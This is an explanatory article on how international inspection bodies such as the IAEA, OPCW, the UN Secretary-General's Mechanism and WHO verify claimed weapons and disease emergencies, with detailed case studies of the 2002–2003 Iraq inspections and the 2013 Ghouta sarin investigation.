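# International inspection bodies as verifiers of claimed emergencies

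## What international inspectors do and what powers they have

Governments set up international inspection bodies to check claims about weapons and disease on one another's territory. Most of the inspectors' work is routine: they count nuclear material, visit chemical plants and follow outbreaks. Occasionally a government gives them the harder task of establishing whether a claimed emergency, such as a gas attack, a secret bomb programme or an epidemic, is real. Companies that build artificial intelligence now announce dangerous incidents too, but no international inspectorate covers those.

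Whoever announces an emergency usually holds the evidence for it. A government that reports an attack on its own soil controls the site, the hospitals and much of the access to witnesses. When a government accuses a rival, the rival controls the site, and the accuser tends to rely on intelligence it will not publish. Other governments have to decide on sanctions, aid or war, often before anyone neutral has investigated. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syria one week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) criticises that decision for skipping the inspection that the treaty offered. Under the treaty timetable, inspectors have 30 days after their return for the report alone. False alarms also do damage. PRIF (2026), a peace research institute in Frankfurt, warns that the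 mere allegation of a biological attack could cause strong psychological reactions and worsen international conflicts.

### The bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, applies safeguards, under which its inspectors account for the nuclear material that a state has declared and look for any that it has not. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, by Olli Heinonen, who once headed the Agency's safeguards department. The Agency's own staff decide where to inspect, within the agreement that each state has signed. They rely on other governments for tips, because finding a clandestine plant usually takes intelligence capabilities that the Agency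 lacks. A Board of Governors of 35 states oversees their work and generally meets five times a year, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024). Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board settles most questions by simple majority and has authority over the Director General. The Agency may report only on whether a state is keeping its safeguards agreement, not on whether it is complying with the wider treaty, and it cannot physically stop anyone from diverting uranium.

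The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its members meet in a Conference and act between sessions through an Executive Council, while a Director-General runs the secretariat and its inspectors. Under Article IX of the Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members vote to do so because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes. By contrast, the IAEA's Board needs a majority before it can order anything. After an inspection, OPCW inspectors report their factual findings and assess how much access and cooperation they got.

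The United Nations has no standing weapons inspectorate, but the Secretary-General can investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks under an authority that the General Assembly granted in 1987 and the Security Council reaffirmed in 1988. The process is described in *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Any member state can report an allegation. Smidovich (2021) points out in *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* that the Secretary-General reviews the evidence before deciding whether to send a team. The Secretary-General then draws the team from a roster of experts and laboratories nominated by governments, and reports the results to all member states. The OPCW normally investigates alleged chemical attacks in its own member states, but only the Secretary-General's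 mechanism covers biological attacks, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have included an investigation mechanism, but they never reached consensus, as a United Nations background paper (2004) records.

The Security Council can also create its own inspectors, with powers that no treaty grants, as it did for Iraq in 1991. It can let them lapse too. UN News (2018) reported that a Russian veto had ended the panel investigating chemical attacks in Syria.

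The World Health Organization (WHO) handles outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. Its governing body, the World Health Assembly, amended them in 2024, and the new text has applied to 182 of those countries since September 2025, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines "verification" as "the provision of information by a State Party". Unlike in arms inspection, the state itself does the verifying, at WHO's request. WHO can act on unofficial sources such as press reports, but it must first consult the government concerned. If that government turns down an offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. The Director-General alone determines whether an event is a "public health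 emergency of international concern", after hearing a committee of experts. The affected state is consulted but has no veto. If it and the Director-General cannot agree within 48 hours, the procedure goes ahead anyway.

### Getting in

After a request for an inspection, inspectors gain access to the site, take samples, send them under seal to a laboratory for analysis, and write a report. A political body may then vote on the report. Many inspections stall at the access stage, and inspectors' legal rights of access vary a good deal.

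The IAEA's most useful inspection right is "complementary access", which allows short-notice visits to places beyond a state's declared nuclear material. A state grants this access by concluding an Additional Protocol with the Agency. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* recounts that member states adopted the model text in 1997, after inspectors in Iraq had uncovered a covert weapons programme that annual inspections had almost entirely missed. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), inspectors on these visits can examine records and take environmental samples. They make such visits selectively. Agency figures cited by Hiroshima for Peace show 140 in a year with 2,262 ordinary inspections. The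 weakness is that the Protocol is voluntary. UNIDIR notes that none of the eight states whose breaches had come before the Agency's Board by 2020 had a Protocol in force at the time.

Where there is no Protocol, the Agency can ask for a special inspection. In Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, a minister explained that these inspections have no fixed notice period and require consultation first, but that the Board can demand one if the matter is essential and urgent. Heinonen counts two attempts. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992 to investigate plutonium experiments under the fallen Ceaușescu regime. North Korea refused one in 1993, even after the Board had made access a legal obligation by declaring it essential and urgent.

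The challenge inspection is much stronger on paper, though it is slower than its 12-hour notice suggests. The rules, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, give the inspected state up to 36 hours to bring the team to the site and another 72 to negotiate the site's boundary, so the state must let inspectors inside within 108 hours. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must begin logging vehicles that leave the site, so that there is at least a record of any convoy that might be removing evidence. Once inside, the team works under "managed access", which allows the hosts to shroud equipment, log off computers and restrict laboratory tests to listed chemicals and their breakdown products, provided they make every reasonable effort to show by other means that they are hiding nothing relevant.

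When an attack is alleged, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* also gives inspectors the right to enter any area the attack could have affected, as well as hospitals and refugee camps.

| Right of access | Notice | Does the state have to consent? | Has anyone used it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA complementary access | 24 hours in most cases; 2 hours on a site already under inspection | It consents in advance, by concluding an Additional Protocol | Yes, routinely | James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies; Hiroshima for Peace |
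| IAEA special inspection | No fixed period | Not once the Board calls access essential and urgent | Twice: Romania (1992), North Korea (1993, refused) | Hansard; Heinonen |
| Challenge inspection (chemical) | At least 12 hours before the team arrives | No | Never, as of 2021 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Investigation of alleged use (chemical) | No fixed period; the Director-General must explain any delay beyond 24 hours in sending a team | No, but the team consults the state about access | Not under this procedure, as of 2021; the OPCW used ad hoc missions in Syria | Chemical Weapons Convention |
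| Secretary-General's Mechanism (chemical and biological) | No fixed period | Yes, in practice | Yes, including Syria in 2013 | UNODA |
| Verification request (health) | The state must reply within 24 hours | Not for the request; yes for any visit | Yes, as part of routine surveillance | WHO |

No state had requested a challenge inspection in more than two decades, and explanations for this are partly guesswork. One deterrent is in the Convention itself. After each challenge inspection, the Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for one. If it did, the Council can consider making that state pay some of the cost.

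The legal rights of entry in the table also don't guarantee access, because inspectors have no police to enforce them. The UN team that went to the Damascus suburbs in 2013 needed an understanding with the Syrian government, separate deals with the opposing armed groups and a five-hour daily ceasefire. Iran has a binding safeguards agreement but has kept inspectors out of key nuclear sites since the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025.

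### From sample to report

After a suspected chemical attack, inspectors collect soil, water, munition fragments, blood and urine. They also take control samples from neighbouring areas to learn what the ground normally contains. They interview survivors and doctors, and they may take part in autopsies.

Samples will persuade a sceptic only if inspectors can show that nobody tampered with them on the way to the laboratory. Inspectors show this with a record called the chain of custody, and the United Nations (2013) described one in detail in its report on the Damascus attack. Inspectors took each sample in front of witnesses, recorded its collection and sealed it. At least one inspector kept the samples in sight or under tamper-proof seal until the team handed them to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport, while Syrian representatives watched. Staff then checked and broke the seals,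 divided the samples, resealed the portions and sent them to separate laboratories, with a receipt for every transfer.

The laboratories are "designated", meaning that the OPCW has tested and approved them. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that they must keep taking part in proficiency tests to hold that status. Using more than one laboratory guards against both mistakes and dishonesty, since one laboratory's wrong result would conflict with another's. The OPCW also prepares control samples and blanks (the same material without the chemical), so it can tell that a laboratory's result is wrong if it reports nerve agent in a blank.

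IAEA inspectors more often begin with a "discrepancy", their term for a gap between a plant's records and their own observations. If the gap involves a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a bomb would need (8 kilograms of plutonium, for example), it becomes a possible "anomaly" and goes to the Director General after the state has had a chance to explain.

Under the Convention, a team investigating an alleged attack must send the Director-General a situation report within 24 hours of arriving. After returning, it has 72 hours to submit a preliminary report and 30 days to submit the final one.

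### What a report may conclude

Fact-finding, which establishes what happened, is distinct from attribution, which names who was responsible. The 2013 UN team had a mandate to "ascertain the facts", and it concluded that rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin had struck the suburbs, but it did not say who fired them. Under the Convention's rules on alleged use, however, inspectors must report any impurities or other clues to a weapon's origin that they come across, so a report that accuses no one can still contain much of the evidence needed to identify who was responsible. Attribution is rarely a problem for the IAEA, because the state that signed the agreement is accountable for any undeclared uranium inspectors find in its facilities.

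A report's wording also depends on the standard of proof, or how strong the evidence must be for the body to state a finding. The UN team wrote of "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, though short of the certainty that a criminal court requires. OPCW teams in Syria have used a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe". Neither phrase comes from the Convention's articles on inspections, which require factual findings but set no threshold. Under the health regulations, WHO's Director-General must weigh "scientific evidence", defined as information offering "a level of proof based on the established and accepted methods of science", which barely sets a threshold.

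The IAEA tends to phrase its conclusions in the negative. After visiting three Ukrainian sites that Russia had made allegations about, the IAEA (2022) announced that it "did not find any indications" of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. That is weaker than saying there were none, and the Agency issued the statement before it had the results of its environmental samples. Negative findings can also count against a state. According to the IAEA's notice to its members, the Board reported North Korea in 1993 both for non-compliance and because the Agency could not verify that no material had gone missing. A government that keeps inspectors out can therefore receive an adverse report even if no one has found a nuclear weapon.

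### The vote

Governments take over once inspectors submit their report. The OPCW's Executive Council decides whether a challenge inspection has revealed a breach. A report under the Secretary-General's Mechanism goes to all UN members, but they are not required to vote on it. The IAEA's Board has the longest, though uneven, record of ruling on inspectors' findings.

Under the IAEA Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but under the model safeguards agreement it "may" report when the Agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. In UNIDIR's reading, the Board has discretion in practice. In the eight cases up to 2020, the Board found four states non-compliant (Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria) and referred them to the Council for action. It reported Romania and Libya "for information purposes only" and did not report Egypt or South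 Korea. Officials also shape the outcome through the wording of their reports. In its 2003 reports on Iran, the secretariat described "failures to report" and avoided the word "non-compliance", which the Board did not adopt until September 2005.

On 9 September 2026, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (The Express Tribune, 2026). The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) presents the Western sponsors' argument that they were completing a step the Statute requires after a finding of non-compliance. Iran's mission called it one more "political resolution". Both positions have some merit. The Board had made its finding in June 2025, and if reporting it was a duty, a majority of governors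 had been willing to leave it undone for almost fifteen months. Russia and China voted against the referral, and each has a veto on the Security Council.

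## Iraq, 2002–2003: inspection findings overruled by war

In 2002 the United States and Britain warned that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. No neutral body could verify this because inspectors had not worked in the country since December 1998. The Security Council sent them back in November 2002. In sixteen weeks they found banned missiles and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. American and British forces invaded despite these findings.

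### Sixteen weeks of inspections

The Council had first imposed inspections on Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA dismantled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had to declare what it owned so that inspectors could verify and destroy it. *An Update on Inspection*, by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix (2003), describes how this too often became a game of "hide and seek". Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme until UNSCOM uncovered it in 1995. The inspectors left at the end of 1998, with a military strike imminent, and a year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Blix led. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years.

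The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002, giving Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. The resolution required immediate, unconditional and active cooperation and let inspectors interview people in private, in Iraq or abroad. False statements in Iraq's weapons declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would count as a "further material breach". Iraq delivered the declaration on 7 December. It was about 12,000 pages long, mostly reprints, and Blix found no new evidence in it on the questions UNSCOM had left open.

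Inspections began on 27 November. UNMOVIC conducted 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA 237 at 148 sites before they stopped, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Inspectors arrived unannounced at barracks, universities, private houses and presidential sites. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) reported prompt access almost everywhere and no convincing evidence that the Iraqis had ever known in advance that a team was coming.

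Foreign intelligence agencies gave the inspectors tips. One led to a scientist's home and a box of papers on enriching uranium with lasers. Others led to sites with nothing banned on them, though some held conventional munitions. Blix concluded that Iraq was moving conventional arms around and that a suspicious convoy was not necessarily carrying banned weapons. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) complained that the information the Agency received had stayed limited, despite an increase towards the end. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

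UNMOVIC's most tangible result was the destruction of Al Samoud 2 missiles. The Council had limited Iraqi missiles to a range of 150 kilometres, but the Al Samoud 2 had reached 183 in Iraq's own tests. Iraq argued that the finished weapon would fall within the limit. UNMOVIC gave the data to experts from several countries, who unanimously concluded that it would not, and Iraq agreed to destroy the missiles under supervision. Iraq had destroyed 72 by 17 March, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2003). In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003), Blix later gave a lower figure, 50 of the 75 missiles deployed, and added that half the warheads and 98% of the engines were still intact when inspectors left.

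### Powell's presentation

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Council on 5 February, using intercepted conversations, satellite pictures and defectors' testimony. Powell (2003), in *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, argued that Iraq had already failed the test in resolution 1441, and that inspectors found nothing because Iraqis cleaned up before they arrived. "Inspectors are inspectors; they are not detectives," he said. There was precedent for this argument, since in 1991 inspectors had searched Iraq's main nuclear sites and seen no sign of a weapons programme until a defector exposed it.

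No inspection could count against this argument, since chemical shells in a bunker would prove Iraq's guilt and an empty bunker would mean Iraq had been tipped off. Powell showed two pictures of munitions bunkers at Taji. One showed what he called a decontamination truck beside them, and the other, taken as inspectors arrived, showed no truck. Blix replied nine days later that Iraq had declared the site and would have expected a visit. He added that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity".

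Powell also presented himself as supporting the inspectors' own assessments, which was partly fair, because Blix's January report had been severe. But when Powell quoted the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, as saying that Iraq's declaration contained nothing new on certain questions open since 1998, he left out the next sentence. In it, ElBaradei said that these questions "do not constitute unresolved disarmament issues" (IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, January 2003). Iraq pointed out the omission in its official reply, which its UN ambassador circulated two weeks later (Aldouri, *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General*, 2003). The same reply misquoted Blix as saying that access was "always" prompt, when he had said "almost always".

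| Issue | Blix and the IAEA, 27 January | Powell, 5 February | Blix and the IAEA, 14 February | Blix and the IAEA, 7 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Consistent with rockets, as Iraq said; still investigating | Most US experts think they are for centrifuges | Still investigating | Not likely to be for centrifuges |
| Uranium from Africa | Too little information | Not mentioned | New information just received | Documents not authentic |
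| Mobile weapons laboratories | Will follow up credible leads | At least seven, on perhaps 18 trucks | Studying ways to survey truck traffic | Several inspections; no evidence |
| Chemical agent | About 1,000 tonnes unaccounted for | A stockpile of 100 to 500 tons | "One must not jump to the conclusion" that missing agent exists | Still unresolved |
| Iraqi cooperation | Good on access, lacking on substance | "A deliberate campaign to prevent any meaningful inspection work" | Access still good; possibly a more active attitude | Accelerating, but not "immediate" |

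### The tubes and the Niger documents

The main physical evidence for a nuclear programme was the high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. They might serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Iraq said it wanted the tubes to make copies of a conventional rocket. Powell admitted that experts disagreed, but he thought the tubes' precision showed that they were not for rockets. Their tolerances were far tighter than those of comparable American rockets, and each batch was more refined than the last. He asked why Iraq would go to such trouble over something that would soon be "blown into shrapnel".

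ElBaradei's March statement, the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, explained the tubes' specifications. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a small number of imported rockets. Their copies had little success, and successive committees changed the specifications to try to rescue the languishing project. Design documents, procurement records and minutes of meetings were all consistent with this history. A team of centrifuge specialists also judged it "highly unlikely" that Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use the tubes for enrichment. Powell was still right that UN resolutions barred Iraq from buying the tubes, as the IAEA had acknowledged in January.

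The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger was easier to test, because it rested on a few documents. The American intelligence estimate on Iraq had cited a foreign service's report of a deal for up to 500 tons of yellowcake, or uranium concentrate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) notes that the analysts who wrote the estimate could not confirm the report, and that the State Department's own intelligence bureau called such claims "highly dubious".

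The IAEA spent months trying to obtain the evidence before it received about a dozen pages of letters and other documents in February 2003. American officials warned at a briefing on 4–5 February that they could not confirm the reports, according to a chronology that the U.S. Department of Justice released as an exhibit. The Agency questioned both governments, which denied any deal. It then obtained genuine correspondence from Niger's government and compared its form, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers. The Agency concluded that the papers were forgeries, and outside experts agreed.

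The forgery was crude. The Independent reported muddled letterheads and dates, and the name of a minister who had resigned 11 years earlier. CNN's (2003) sources said the president's signature looked "childlike". The quantity should also have raised doubts. An IAEA official pointed out in Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* that a French company controlled Niger's two uranium mines and had sold their whole output in advance, so nobody could divert 500 tons unnoticed.

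In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the American national laboratory PNNL, the inspector who examined the papers recalled that he needed only a couple of hours to see they were wrong. He was more disturbed that they had first passed through so many hands in national intelligence services. He thought analysts had shaped their work to please their superiors, who wanted proof of a nuclear programme. The American chronology also points to a more mundane reason. The translations the CIA received on 7 February did not reproduce the errors of format and grammar that gave the originals away.

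ElBaradei announced the result on 7 March. Four days later the CIA wrote in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) that it did "not dispute" the finding. Powell responded publicly, "If that information is inaccurate, fine." He said that other nuclear questions remained open, and the IAEA agreed that a forged contract could not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium elsewhere. The inspectors won this argument outright, but that did not change the American position.

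### Mobile laboratories, anthrax and VX

Powell's most vivid charge was that Iraq made germ weapons in trucks and railway cars. His main source was an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed to have supervised one of these mobile plants. The engineer said production began at midnight on Thursdays because UNSCOM would not inspect on the Muslim holy day. Powell cited three other sources and showed diagrams based on their descriptions.

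UNMOVIC did inspect on Fridays. It had heard about mobile plants before it entered Iraq, and it looked for places where they could connect to water, power and other services. Inspectors found food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. This evidence was weaker than the IAEA's on the tubes, because a few visits could hardly rule out 18 trucks somewhere on Iraq's roads. Blix did not claim that they had.

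Everyone agreed that Iraq had once made anthrax and the nerve agent VX, but inspectors had evidence against its account of these old stocks. Iraq said it had produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and secretly destroyed it all in 1991. Blix told the Council in January that there were "strong indications" that Iraq had made more and had kept some of it after that date. Iraq had also failed to declare some 650 kilograms of imported growth medium, enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The page listing the import was missing, and the omission appeared deliberate because someone had renumbered the pages around it. Iraq said it had made a few tonnes of poor-quality VX and had never put it into weapons, but UNMOVIC had information suggesting that the agent was purer and had been used in weapons production.

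Blix based his figure of 1,000 tonnes of missing chemical agent on a discrepancy between two Iraqi counts. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000 dropped. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Iraq might have hidden them, or one of the two counts might have been wrong.

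Powell repeated the figure correctly but a few minutes later told the Council flatly that "Saddam Hussein has chemical weapons." Blix had said that Iraq might have overlooked the few empty warheads found in January, or that they could be the tip of an iceberg. Powell treated the second possibility as fact and asked when the Council would see the rest of the iceberg. He also credited the discovery of Iraq's VX programme to the defection of Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, but did not mention that Kamal had said Iraq destroyed its weapons.

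### Who had to prove what

Iraqi officials maintained that they had no banned weapons and that the Council should presume them innocent until proven guilty. Iraq's foreign minister wrote that the demand to "prove a negative" served political ends. Powell replied that the Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq, and Blix agreed on that point. Blix said that if weapons were missing, Iraq had to produce them or show convincingly that they were gone, and that finding the evidence was not the inspectors' task.

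Blix would not conclude from Iraq's failure to account for its anthrax that it still had any. The failure was a breach of a Security Council resolution, and the Council could respond with more inspections, continued sanctions or force. Only possession of anthrax was a threat urgent enough to rule out waiting, but Washington's case for war in March treated the breach as if it proved possession. In June Blix told the Council that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that missing weapons still existed.

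It is less clear whether Iraq could have met the burden. It said it had destroyed its biological weapons records along with the weapons. It offered to measure anthrax and VX residues at the dumping grounds, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted they could work out quantities poured into the ground twelve years earlier. Excavation was more successful. Iraq claimed to have destroyed 157 R-400 bombs, built to carry biological agents, and the excavations and UNSCOM's earlier finds together accounted for 128 of them. Liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax, which was consistent with Iraq's account.

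That inspectors cannot prove a negative was a fair objection to any quick verdict on biological weapons, but a poor one to a verdict on the nuclear programme, which Powell had also described as a threat. ElBaradei told the Council in February 2003 that the IAEA could assess the presence or absence of a nuclear weapons programme even without a state's full cooperation. Uranium enrichment needs large plants and special materials, and it leaves traces. When the Agency sampled Iraq's rivers in December 2002, it detected radioisotopes from permitted medical use, good evidence that the method was sensitive. Biological weapons are harder to rule out because a few thousand litres of anthrax leave much less to find.

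### UNSCOM and espionage

The best remaining evidence on many of the unanswered questions was in people's memories, but Iraqis were reluctant to talk. UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews and got 14. Scientists wanted an official present or a tape recorder running. Blix suggested that this was perhaps so they could prove they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. The IAEA interviewed 17 people of its choosing, only two of them alone and untaped. In February Iraq handed over a list of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons. Inspectors had time to see only a handful of the witnesses to the 1991 destruction.

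Fear of the regime was probably the main reason, but the regime could also point to UNSCOM's history. In its reply to Powell, Iraq accused the United States of having used UNSCOM to spy on it, and claimed that UNSCOM's former chief, Rolf Ekeus, and the American inspector Scott Ritter had both acknowledged this. Iraqi officials now complained that UNMOVIC's questions were of an intelligence character. Blix called these allegations far-fetched and told the Council that the new inspectors served the United Nations and "report to no one else". According to Powell, Iraq's vice president accused the inspectors of espionage, which Powell took as a veiled warning that cooperating with them was treason. Iraq denied that its officials had ever made such an accusation.

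The damage is hard to measure, because UNMOVIC got into almost every building it wanted to see. It was probably greatest in interviews, where an Iraqi scientist had to judge who might eventually hear the answers. UNMOVIC could not solve the problem by avoiding intelligence agencies. Blix believed that inspectors in such a closed society needed defectors and government intelligence, and some of the most important nuclear discoveries of 1991 had come from a government's tip.

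### Why the inspectors ran out of time

By March 2003, both supporters and opponents of war could cite the inspectors' reports. UNMOVIC's written report at the end of February called the results in disarmament "very limited so far". A week later, Blix said Iraq had stepped up its efforts since the end of January, scrapping missiles and digging up bombs. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation under Sir John Chilcot that reported in 2016, France, Germany and Russia thought inspections could continue. The United States and Britain replied that Iraq was making concessions only because troops were massed on its border. Blix partly agreed, as he thought outside pressure might well explain why his teams had better access than UNSCOM ever did.

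Blix estimated that the key remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". The IAEA thought that two or three more months would have let it give credible assurance, though never certainty, that Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme. The military schedule did not allow that much time. The Iraq Inquiry found that at the end of January, before Powell spoke, Prime Minister Tony Blair had accepted an American timetable for military action by mid-March. By early March the American administration was unwilling to let inspections continue.

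Britain and the United States sought a second resolution. The draft, which the Iraq Inquiry reproduces, stated that Iraq would have failed to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that Iraq had fully cooperated. Iraq would therefore fail by default if the Council could not agree, and either sponsor could have vetoed a finding of cooperation. The sponsors abandoned the draft for lack of support. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the inspectors' evidence of undeclared activities had not convinced a majority of Council members that force was necessary.

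Inspections ended on 17 March, after a warning of military action, and the last international staff left the next day. The war began on 19 March. Blix presented UNMOVIC's programme of future work to the Council that day, and he recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003) that the Council "naturally took no decision" on it.

### What turned up after the invasion

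The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the occupied country without the access problems the inspectors had faced. In its main report, in 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no sign of a biological weapons programme after 1996. It also judged that two captured trailers, which American officials had presented as the mobile germ factories, were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen. Powell had been closer to the truth about Saddam's intentions. The group believed that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended, and that he had been content to let Iran think he might still have weapons.

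The inspectors were right about the aluminium tubes and the nuclear programme, and right not to assume that weapons unaccounted for still existed. Blix's suspicions about leftover anthrax proved wrong, but he had presented them as suspicions. Iraq had told the truth about having no stockpiles, but few governments were inclined to believe it because its records were so poor and it had lied so often before.

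Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry said in a public statement that Britain had joined the invasion "before the peaceful options for disarmament had been exhausted". The South China Morning Post quoted Chilcot as saying that Blair's government had presented the threat with "certainty that was not justified". The Independent's *Chilcot report finds Tony Blair went to war in Iraq* quotes him on the flawed intelligence: "They were not challenged, and they should have been." The intelligence may have gone unchallenged inside the British government, but in the Security Council Blix had questioned the Taji pictures a month before the invasion, and ElBaradei had rejected the tubes and the Niger documents as evidence twelve days before it.

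## Ghouta, 2013: the UN confirms sarin but may not name the attacker

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area of opposition-held suburbs around Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. A UN inspection team was already in Damascus. Within four weeks it confirmed that someone had used sarin, but its mandate did not allow it to say who. Governments, journalists and rocket engineers then used the measurements in its report to argue about who had fired the rockets.

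### Syria's invitation

Syria had asked for the inspectors after a gas killed 20 people, by the government's later count, on 19 March 2013 in Khan al-Assal, a village near Aleppo where the army held a position. The government blamed a rebel rocket, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon agreed within a day to its request for an impartial investigation. He chose Åke Sellström, a Swedish chemical weapons expert and former UNSCOM chief inspector, to lead it.

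France and Britain also wanted the team to investigate alleged attacks in Homs and near Damascus. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Searching for the Smoking Gun* (2014), Sellström recalled that Ban would send inspectors to Khan al-Assal only if they could also visit some of the other places. Syria answered that unfriendly states should have no say in what the UN investigated on Syrian territory. The Secretary-General's Mechanism gives inspectors no right of entry, so an advance team waited in Cyprus for five weeks and then left. The UN and Syria agreed on terms only in mid-August, according to the team's final report, published in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August with 14 days to investigate three incidents.

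### Five days' wait, seven and a half hours on site

The attack on Ghouta came three days later. Ban asked Syria for access on 22 August and sent his disarmament chief, Angela Kane, to negotiate it. Syria agreed on 25 August. CBW Events' *Syria and Chemical Weapons* (2018), a chronology of the crisis, quotes US Secretary of State John Kerry as saying this was "too late to be credible" because Syria had spent the interval shelling the area and destroying evidence. Sellström found this second delay "more suggestive" than the first. But he thought it could also have innocent explanations, such as the danger to his team, or less innocent ones unrelated to sarin, such as reluctance to let outsiders see the suffering in besieged suburbs.

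On 26 August snipers fired repeatedly at the UN team's lead vehicle in the buffer zone between the two sides. Syria Direct's *Rebel Reassurance* (2013) reported that rebels had promised safe passage shortly before. State television blamed "terrorists", according to IBTimes UK's *Syria* (2013). The UN did not identify the snipers. The inspectors fetched another car and went back the same day.

The UN inspectors spent two hours in Moadamiyah, in western Ghouta, and five and a half hours over two later days in Zamalka and Ein Tarma, in the east. The daily ceasefires limited their time, and they did not know their route until the last moment. They depended heavily on the opposition. A local rebel leader took "custody" of the team, controlled the crowds and helped it reach witnesses, and a local doctor prepared rooms for taking samples.

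### How sarin leaves traces

Sarin is a liquid that evaporates readily. Water breaks it down by removing its fluorine atom, leaving isopropyl methylphosphonic acid (IPMPA). IPMPA is strong evidence of sarin because it has almost no other source. It slowly turns into methylphosphonic acid, which is weaker evidence because other nerve agents, such as VX, also break down into it. Chemists also look for diisopropyl methylphosphonate (DIMP), a by-product of making sarin.

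Sarin disables acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that switches off signals from nerves to muscles and glands. Victims' pupils shrink, they salivate and convulse, and they may stop breathing. The kidneys clear most of the IPMPA within days, but some sarin binds to proteins in the blood, mainly albumin and butyrylcholinesterase, a related enzyme. A laboratory can detect the bound fragments for several weeks, until the body replaces the proteins. The laboratory can treat the plasma with fluoride, which releases the bound agent as sarin, or cut up the protein and identify the pieces that carry the fragment.

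Local doctors, using the team's checklist, presented 80 survivors. The inspectors examined 36 and took blood from the 34 who agreed. The United Nations reported that one designated laboratory found evidence of sarin exposure in 31 of the blood samples and another in 29. Fourteen of 15 urine samples were positive at the only laboratory that had finished testing them, and all three hair samples were negative. These results show that people with symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning had absorbed sarin, which is far harder to stage than a rocket fragment. They do not show how many people in Ghouta the sarin reached, because the team had asked for severe cases.

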